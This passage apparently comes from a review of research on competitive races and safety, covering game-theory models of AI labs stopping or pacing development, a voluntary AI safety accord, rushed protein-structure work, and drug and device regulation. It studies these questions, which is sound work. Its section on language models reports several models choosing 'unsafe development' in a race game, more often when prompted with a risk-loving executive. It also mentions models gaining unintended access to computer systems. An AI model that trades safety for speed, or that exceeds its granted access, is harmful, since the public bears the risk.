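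If news takes two years on average to arrive in the example above, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. Above 17 per cent, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise be likely to race on, which limits the chance of an endless race. At 50 per cent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4 per cent.

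These percentages are low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous, so a firm gives up little by trusting its rival. They can't be used to estimate how much trust real developers would need.

Faster detection can make an early stop harder to sustain. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3 per cent. The table shows the value of each option in years of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the second and third columns, a rational rival is assumed to stop now, as agreed. In the fourth, it is assumed to stop only after hearing that the firm has stopped.

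| Average time for news to arrive | Stop now, as agreed | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The agreement to stop holds only when news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes three years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that each firm does better to stop as agreed. If it takes one year, each firm does better to wait, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse than racing at that delay, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months. At three months, for example, a firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow.

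A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low. Even at three months, the chance that two rational firms never stop could be as high as 56 per cent under the paper's bound.

The results also assume that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that if systems already built stayed dangerous, a firm would have reason to stop only if further development increased the danger. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race, and firms already facing great risk would have less to lose by adding to it. If firms could resume development after stopping, the upper limit would no longer hold, although the threat of resuming might also lead firms to stop earlier.

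### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). Safety advances at a fixed rate g between zero and one, whatever the firms do. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's technology exceeds what current safety work can handle, and the hazard rate can rise as that gap widens. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up with the existing technology.

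Racing means developing at full speed, which is set to one, and pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps capability even with safety. A firm's own development at full speed makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. Racing and pacing can be compared using the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard.

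When both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. When both race, profits grow at α − β, but the firms face the effective hazard. Racing together therefore beats pacing together if the effective hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β).

Now consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows from speed one to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress costs it the same either way, so β drops out. Slowing down for a while, until the rival catches up, pays only if the effective hazard is above

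(1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. In the equilibria here, firms respond to current capabilities and safety, not to past actions.

| Effective hazard | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In the paper's example, which has an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If it races, it earns 0.345, measured against its current profit. If it slows down, it earns about 0.370 if its rival then paces alongside it, but only 0.340 if the rival races throughout. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only in the equilibrium where the rival paces, even though both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology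 is.

Faster safety progress (a higher g) favours pacing because firms lose less growth by staying within the threshold. If the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does patience when the hazard rises as the race goes on. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

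Whether level firms pause also depends on how far capability is above the threshold at the start. If it is only a little above, they pause and let safety catch up. If it is far above, a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger for too long, so they race even in the pacing equilibrium. If the firms delay an agreement to pace, it may therefore become impossible.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms value pacing at least as much as racing. But the most profitable agreement need not be the safest, because sufficiently patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

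### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies have internal models that their rivals know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

The lag gives a firm time to cheat. If it secretly races while its rival paces itself, it will have a lead by the time the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but cannot take that lead away. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

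The table uses the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 per period and a constant hazard rate above the threshold. The longest lags follow from the paper's equations.

| Hazard rate per period | Average time to disaster when racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 periods | None |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 1.0 or less | Any |

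Just above the lower cutoff, pacing fails with even a very short lag, but with a hazard rate of 1.0 or more, it holds at any lag. Racing together also remains an equilibrium, at least in the sense that neither firm would gain by changing its initial plan alone.

One remedy is for firms to disclose internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who track a company's internal research, and give the evaluation organisation METR as an example. Shortening the lag always helps in their model because each firm knows that the other is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms may doubt each other's rationality, faster news could also tempt them to wait for proof.

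### Three labs and a common rule

Gan quantifies the effect of competition in an illustrative scenario where three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by 2.5.

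Each lab puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before models become very capable. A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
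|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the harm their own research adds, but still compete | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs ignore harm to each other, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost halts capability research, but takeoff still ends after 69 months because the supply of computing power doubles every six months. A rule that allows only a year of extra delay leaves much of the danger in place.

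Whether a lab accepts another month of delay depends on how much that month would reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts this total by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from receiving profits later. A racing lab bears only a third of the harm its speed adds, so it would need a cut three times as large, 0.75 points, to offset that loss. Waiting would also lower its chance of winning the prize, reducing its expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Offsetting this second loss takes another 7.5 points, again three times the loss, so the lab will wait only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 points.

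### How much is due to the contest

The difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule has two causes. Labs compete to win, and they ignore some of the harm their research adds. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference if the calculation removes it first, 39 per cent if labs first start counting all the harm, and 65 per cent on average. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives winning three times as much weight, relative to harm, as a lab that counts all of it.

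In Gan's less dangerous scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, these shares fall to 69, 20 and 44 per cent. Uncounted harm then matters slightly more than the contest, so the calculation does not support a general claim that competition for the prize causes most of the danger.

The inputs are scenario judgements, not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the racing labs' research share is 50 per cent, but no strength of contest can produce that share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

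The case for delay also depends on safety knowledge accumulating over time. If it did not, slower development would only prolong exposure to danger, and in this calibration even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

### One lab slows down alone

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals still compete with each other for the prize, and their research endangers all three labs.

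The rivals might even speed up. When all three labs are behaving almost alike, the rivals respond to a small slowdown by going faster if the prize is worth less than three times the stake each lab keeps whether or not it wins. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that stake, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold in Gan's model either, because each lab would gain by returning to a faster pace than the common rule sets.

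Complete openness would remove both reasons to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together. Each lab would then weigh the full danger to the labs against its own gain, as under the common rule. In practice, labs would publish with delays and keep some research secret, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

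### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including whether the models gain unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord creates no law, no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

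Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab with as much to gain from going faster as before. But if the accord led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 per cent.

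This conclusion covers only what the model includes, and Gan does not measure how well the audits would work. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, outside evaluators can help firms pace by showing rivals what a company has built internally. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so its auditors would have this effect only if competitors learned the relevant findings some other way.

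### What would make a firm wait

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to find out soon enough and stop too. This takes some trust in the rival, which better monitoring cannot fully replace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm will pace if the danger outweighs the extra growth from racing and it expects its rival to pace too. Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead has reason to slow down for a while even if its rival always races. In Gan's model, a lab waits only if arriving first becomes less valuable, if it has to count more of the harm it causes, or if a rule binds all the labs.

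The main difference is whether firms can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can promise to stay slow only while the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they learn about a rival, and voluntary restraint depends on this. Gan's finding that a pledge would fail therefore results partly from ruling out such responses, and Gan accepts that the outcome could change if labs could observe each other's leads and change their strategies. Over 18 months, a real company could probably notice a rival's faster pace and respond, but perhaps not before the rival had gained a lasting lead.

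All three papers assume that firms know how the danger depends on their choices. None lets firms learn from a small accident that the technology is more or less dangerous than they thought, and none counts harm to the public in the firms' decisions. Firms also do not choose how much to spend on safety. Safety advances by itself in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and Gan fixes the safety share.

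None of the models includes a choice of how long to test a finished product. The closest feature is the lag before deployment in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but its length is fixed and testing during it finds no faults. If a firm lengthened this lag by testing its products in secret, its rivals would have to wait longer to find out whether it had kept to the agreed pace. Longer tests could then make each release safer while making an agreement to slow development harder to sustain, unless the firm let outsiders see the products it was testing.

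## Rushed work in protein science and in race experiments

According to the stopping rule, a hidden rival should make a firm stop testing sooner. Checking this requires data on how much competition there was, how long the work took and how good the result was, and companies rarely publish all three. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, leave a record of all three in a public database. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to measure how competition affects the quality of research.

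### Why scientists rush the best projects

In their model, two scientists have the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, and investing more raises the chance of success. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing. Quality, Q, rises with time, but more and more slowly. The finished project is worth P·Q, where P, its potential, is what the finding would be worth if the work were perfect. The first to publish receives a larger share of this value than the second. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started, or when.

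If the rival's behaviour stays the same, a project's potential, P, does not affect how long a scientist should work on it, because doubling P doubles both the reward for better work and the loss from coming second. Important projects are rushed more only because a larger P leads both scientists to invest more in getting started, which makes each more likely to have a rival.

Suppose quality after m years of work is 1 − e^(−m) and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Suppose also that any rival who has started did so at a random time up to a year before or after the scientist. If the first to publish gets the full value, the model's equations give these results.

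| Chance that a rival has started | Years of work if second place gets half | Quality | Years of work if second place gets nothing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.93 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

### Measuring haste

The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018, most of them from X-ray crystallography. Scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a model of its atoms until the model fits the resulting pattern. They decide for themselves when the fit is good enough, much as a firm decides when to stop testing.

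| Quantity | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Predicted citations in the first three years, based on facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type and species and the number of earlier papers about it | The prediction explains only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations |
| Competition | Whether another team had already deposited a near-identical structure when the first team's became public | It misses rivals that a scientist feared but that never got that far |
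| Time | From collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | It leaves out growing the crystal and includes writing the paper |
| Quality | An index of how detailed the data are, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many bond angles are implausible | It may reflect how hard the protein was as well as how careful the team was |

The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. About 16,200 came from ordinary university and company laboratories.

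Within that group, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th, against a base rate of about 6 per cent. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the median to the 25th percentile.

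### Is competition the cause?

Allowing for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to how hard a protein is to solve, reduces the quality gap by only about a tenth, so any greater difficulty of important proteins probably explains little of it. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remains between projects led by the same person, so it cannot be due only to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in time shrinks to about six weeks and is no longer statistically significant.

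A better comparison is with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. They publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of structures for high-potential proteins, quality should fall just as much for these groups. It did fall as potential rose, but by about 0.4 standard deviations less than in other laboratories. The groups also spent more time on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other scientists spent less.

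Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition and consider the estimate conservative, because the genomics groups may compete a little too. But it is conservative only if any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally, and the genomics groups differ from other scientists in more than their concern about rivals. They tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins, and they finish over a year sooner on average, partly because they often write no paper.

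In the most direct test, teams in an observed race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that observed races are a poor measure of the threat scientists perceive, because a scientist who fears a rival will hurry even if none appears.

They therefore used whether the protein is human, which should affect the threat but not the difficulty. Human proteins have more medical uses and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. This method links that increase to about two months less work and a fall in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. It assumes that whether a protein is human affects quality only through competition. That might be wrong if, for example, scientists accept rougher models of human proteins because even a rough model is medically useful.

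A survey experiment avoids these problems by varying the threat of competition at random. Hill and Stein contacted just over 3,000 structural biologists, of whom 309 completed the survey. They asked some to imagine a project on which they almost certainly had no rival, and others one on which they almost certainly did. Those without a rival said they would take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those with one. The group with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, and their average score for planned checks was 3.4 per cent lower. Plans to repeat the main experiment and to run additional ones fell by 5 to 10 per cent.

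Planned time fell by a third, but planned checking fell much less. The scientists may have meant to work harder each month, or they may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks. In a wider survey with 8,237 responses, planned time fell in every field of science and planned checking fell in nearly all. This is good evidence that believing they have a rival makes scientists plan to finish sooner, though how much quality suffers is less certain.

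### The cost of repairing rushed work

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein generally takes more detail. About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories do not meet a proposed resolution standard for drug design.

Other teams often solve the same protein structure again, and their improved versions close about three-quarters of the quality gap. The repeat work is expensive because it usually takes a new crystal and new data. In an example from the paper, a scientist could produce a good structure in a year but publishes a rough one after six months. Another team then spends a year producing the good one, so the work takes 18 months instead of 12.

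Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that competition had made worse, assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure. Allowing for different costs per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These figures do not subtract the benefit of having a rough structure earlier.

Rushing does much less harm when others can build on the first version. Hill and Stein give the example of a survey of bird proteins, which another scientist could extend without repeating any of it. By the same reasoning, releasing a product early does a firm less harm if the firm can fix a fault without rebuilding the product.

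### Fear of being beaten

*Scooped!* (2025), a companion paper by the same two economists, finds that a team that comes second still receives part of the credit, so these races are not winner-take-all. Yet the structural biologists they surveyed overestimated both the risk of being beaten and how much they would lose if they were.

The survey experiment in *Race to the Bottom* also suggests that scientists expect a lot of competition. Respondents estimated a 57 per cent chance that another team was working on a very similar project if their own was likely to appear in a mid-ranking journal, and a 72 per cent chance if it was likely to appear in a leading one. In the database, only about 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in an observed race. The figures are not directly comparable, because the database shows only races in which both teams almost finished.

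People act on the threat they perceive, so exaggerated fear alone can shorten their work. Overestimating both the risk of being beaten and the loss from coming second shortens it more than either mistake does by itself. In the running example, if the true hazard rate is 0.1 a month and the second prize is 80, the firm should test for 4.1 months.

| What the firm believes | Months of testing | Expected harm remaining |
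|---|---|---|
| The truth | 4.1 | 13 |
| Hazard rate is 0.2 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Second prize is 60 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Both | 3.0 | 22 |

Better information about how often teams are beaten and what happens to them afterwards could therefore improve the quality of work without changing the rewards.

### Racing for a two-pound prize

Scientists lose nothing by stating their plans in a survey, but participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) played for money. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices and progress. The game lasted at least five rounds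 and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

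The rules imply the following average earnings.

| A player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe in one early round | Always safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

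At the two higher risks, both players do much better if they always play safe than if they always play unsafe. But a single unsafe round beats a rival who always plays safe, and it adds little risk even when the maximum is 90 per cent. A very small advantage wins the whole prize, as a short lead does in the race to release first.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at the higher risk. A player's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices either.

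The researchers later added the 10 per cent level, at which players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time. The difference between levels is weak evidence that risk mattered, because the researchers ran the three levels on different dates with different mixes of nationalities, and the difference was not significant after they controlled for players' characteristics.

The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option roughly doubled when the rival had just chosen it. This came from an exploratory analysis of 338 players and does not prove that one choice caused the next.

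The finding in the paper's title is less secure. On average, players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical result depends on how the data are analysed. In one analysis, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices after a round in which both had played safe, but this association was barely significant. It was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices, and it ran in the opposite direction in simpler analyses. The influence of a player's position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because players who often choose unsafe tend to get ahead. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that players match a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them take more risks.

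### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves and compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
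| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its games did not follow the same patterns. People varied widely in their behaviour, while most models kept to a narrow range.

The rival's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

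The instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game itself. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

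A model may also play without understanding its position. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The results for the seven models therefore show how they responded to particular prompts, and are poor evidence of how a company, or even the same model in another setting, would weigh speed against safety.

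### From players to firms

In both studies of this game, every player always had a rival. Without a comparison group that played alone, neither study can show that competition made players act less safely. The survey of scientists did vary competition, but it measured only what they said they would do.

A player who suffered a setback in the game lost a few pounds and harmed nobody else, whereas a firm may face bankruptcy, lawsuits and the loss of its reputation. Those risks could make a firm more careful, although limited liability could make it less so. Firms also decide through managers and boards over months, while the players had two minutes for each choice. The share of unsafe choices in the game therefore cannot be used to estimate how often firms would cut testing short.

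Games like this are more useful for comparing rules. If players acted more safely when the loser received part of the prize, or when they could not see each other's progress, that would be evidence that the same change makes people facing the same incentives more careful. A more direct test of the models of release timing would give players a finished product, let them pay for more testing, and vary whether they had a rival.

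## Rivalry and testing in drugs, devices, software and vehicles

Competition between companies is less well documented than competition between structural biologists. Regulators publish approval dates for drugs and devices and collect reports of later harm, but firms rarely reveal how long they could have waited or which rivals they feared. Studies of drugs, medical devices and software therefore tend to cover only part of the chain from a close rival to shorter testing to later faults, and their results are mixed.

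### Drugs licensed in a rush

Large drug companies buy the rights to many of the drugs they develop from small biotechnology firms. This is normally slow, because a buyer may screen candidates from 80 to 100 firms to find one or two worth licensing, and checking the science and negotiating a contract can then take most of a year or longer. Hermosilla (2021), in *Rushed Innovation*, studied buyers that were in a hurry because one of their own drugs had just failed in phase 3, the last stage of clinical trials before a company applies for approval.

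An earlier version of the paper, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), covers 20 of the largest drug companies from 2001 to 2015. Hermosilla compared companies that had just had a phase 3 failure with similar companies that had not. Among those that reacted, a failure raised the chance of licensing another drug within a year by about 8 percentage points, an increase of almost half. The drugs they licensed in that year were about 10 per cent less likely than others to reach the market, according to Hermosilla's summary for the professional association ACRP, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020). Rushed negotiations may have produced poor contracts that later led to disputes between the partners, or the buyers may have checked the drugs less carefully.

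The pressure in this study came from a company's own failure, not a rival's progress. Larger companies with strong market positions were more likely to react, so fear of falling behind competitors may have played some part, but Hermosilla did not measure it. The drugs failed before they reached the market, so the study shows wasted development rather than the harm in the timing models, which comes from dangerous products on sale.

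### Price competition and recalls

Recalls are a closer measure of later faults. Ball, Shah and Wowak examined 939 recalls by 64 drug companies between 2002 and 2014 (Mendoza College of Business, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*). Ball writes in *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* (The Conversation) that intense competition from generic drugs led to more recalls for severely hazardous manufacturing faults.

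A generic drug maker cannot change the drug's design but has a lot of freedom in how to manufacture it. Shah suggested to Medical Xpress (2018) that companies under pressure may hire less experienced staff, service their equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients.

More competitive markets had fewer recalls for minor faults. In an interview, *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*, the researchers suggested that companies in these markets may skip a recall when they have a choice, to avoid bad publicity. Counting all recalls could therefore make a competitive market look safer than it is. Recalls for severe faults are the better measure because managers probably have less choice about them.

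The study is fairly good evidence that price competition can lower quality, but the recalls don't show that rivals shorten each other's testing periods. These faults arise in drugs that a regulator has already approved, and a company does not get its drug to market sooner by servicing its machines less often.

### Hurry without a rival

Regulators hurry too, although they have no competitors. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in their data. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's most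 severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs changes the result noticeably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but replied that the FDA had missed many too. In a larger analysis, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs, so the link between formal deadlines and harm is in dispute.

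Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where there was no formal deadline. Of the roughly 8,200 approvals they collected from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19 per cent fell in December, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease from the same year. American approvals also bunched in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year.

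Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to clear their desks before a break. They checked several other explanations:

- December drugs were no more novel than others, so regulators were probably not saving the hardest cases for the end of the year.
- Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but allowing for this in the American data did not remove the difference.
- Companies might have timed their applications to get a lax December review. Drugs whose review was due to end in December, however, had no more adverse effects than others.

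Doctors and patients do not report every problem, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the problem. A faster review can still benefit some patients if regulators are usually too cautious.

For the study of rivalry, these results mainly show that the choice of comparison group matters. A company may hurry to meet a year-end budget deadline, a trade fair date or a promise to investors. Comparing its rushed products with its others can show that haste does harm, but not that a competitor caused the haste.

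### Learning from a rival's failed trial

A firm can also learn from a competitor's decision that its own project is not worth finishing. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) studied drug projects in phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. When a competitor abandons a similar drug, the firm gains a larger share of the market if its own drug succeeds, but it also learns that the underlying idea may be wrong.

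Suppose finishing a trial costs 20, and the drug has a 30 per cent chance of earning 100. The firm expects to earn 30, so it carries on. Then its rival's drug fails. Success would now be worth 150, because the firm would have the market to itself, but its chance of success drops to 10 per cent, because the two drugs work in the same way. The firm now expects to earn only 15, which is less than the cost of finishing, so it stops.

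Krieger measured how often firms ended projects before and after such news, and compared this with how often they ended projects that the news did not concern.

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Same technology, same disease market | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different market | Rose by 18% |
| Different technology, same market | No change on average |

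Firms therefore responded more to the bad news about the technology than to the good news about the market. Losing a competitor encouraged firms to continue only when the failed drug used a different technology and there was little other competition. Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time, which would look as if one firm had learned from the other's failure. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have failed on their own and found the same pattern.

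This learning gives a follower its advantage in a war of attrition. But Krieger describes drug development as a race in which firms have very little reason to wait for competitors' results, because patents are strong and trials are long and expensive. Firms use a rival's bad news when it arrives, but they do not seem to delay their own projects to wait for it. Projects in the last stage of trials also responded less to such news, so a firm close to release may be the least willing to act on problems found in a rival's product.

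### When the first device takes longest

In medical devices, the regulator can make being first to market less attractive. Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than later firms, which implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. The conference version of the paper covers 1977 to 2007 and compares each pioneer with the next firm in its category.

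The delay takes up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The share of firms short of money was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers, which suggests that some firms let others go first because they cannot afford the wait.

The novelty of the technology had little effect on how long the review took. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Pioneers seem to have waited longer because the FDA had not yet decided what evidence it wanted, and later firms benefited once it had. The extra months therefore did not necessarily mean better testing. Publishing guidelines would reduce this second-mover advantage, which could bring new devices to patients sooner but also give firms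 more reason to race.

Stern notes that earlier studies of drugs found the opposite, with pioneers getting through approval faster, so regulators do not always slow pioneers down, even within medicine.

### More competitors without more harm

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined sudden increases in the number of competitors that occurred when the FDA moved established types of device into a less strict class. If competition always led firms to sell worse products, injuries should increase after such changes.

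Makers of class III devices need approval based on clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of class II devices usually have to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million and delays the product by ten months. Makers of class I devices generally have to do no more than register their facilities. Rogers compared the types of device that changed class with similar types that did not, and found no sign that trends in the two groups had differed before the change.

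| Change | Entry by new firms | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses | Rose by 600% | Rose, but not significantly |
| Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing | Rose by 72% | Fell significantly |

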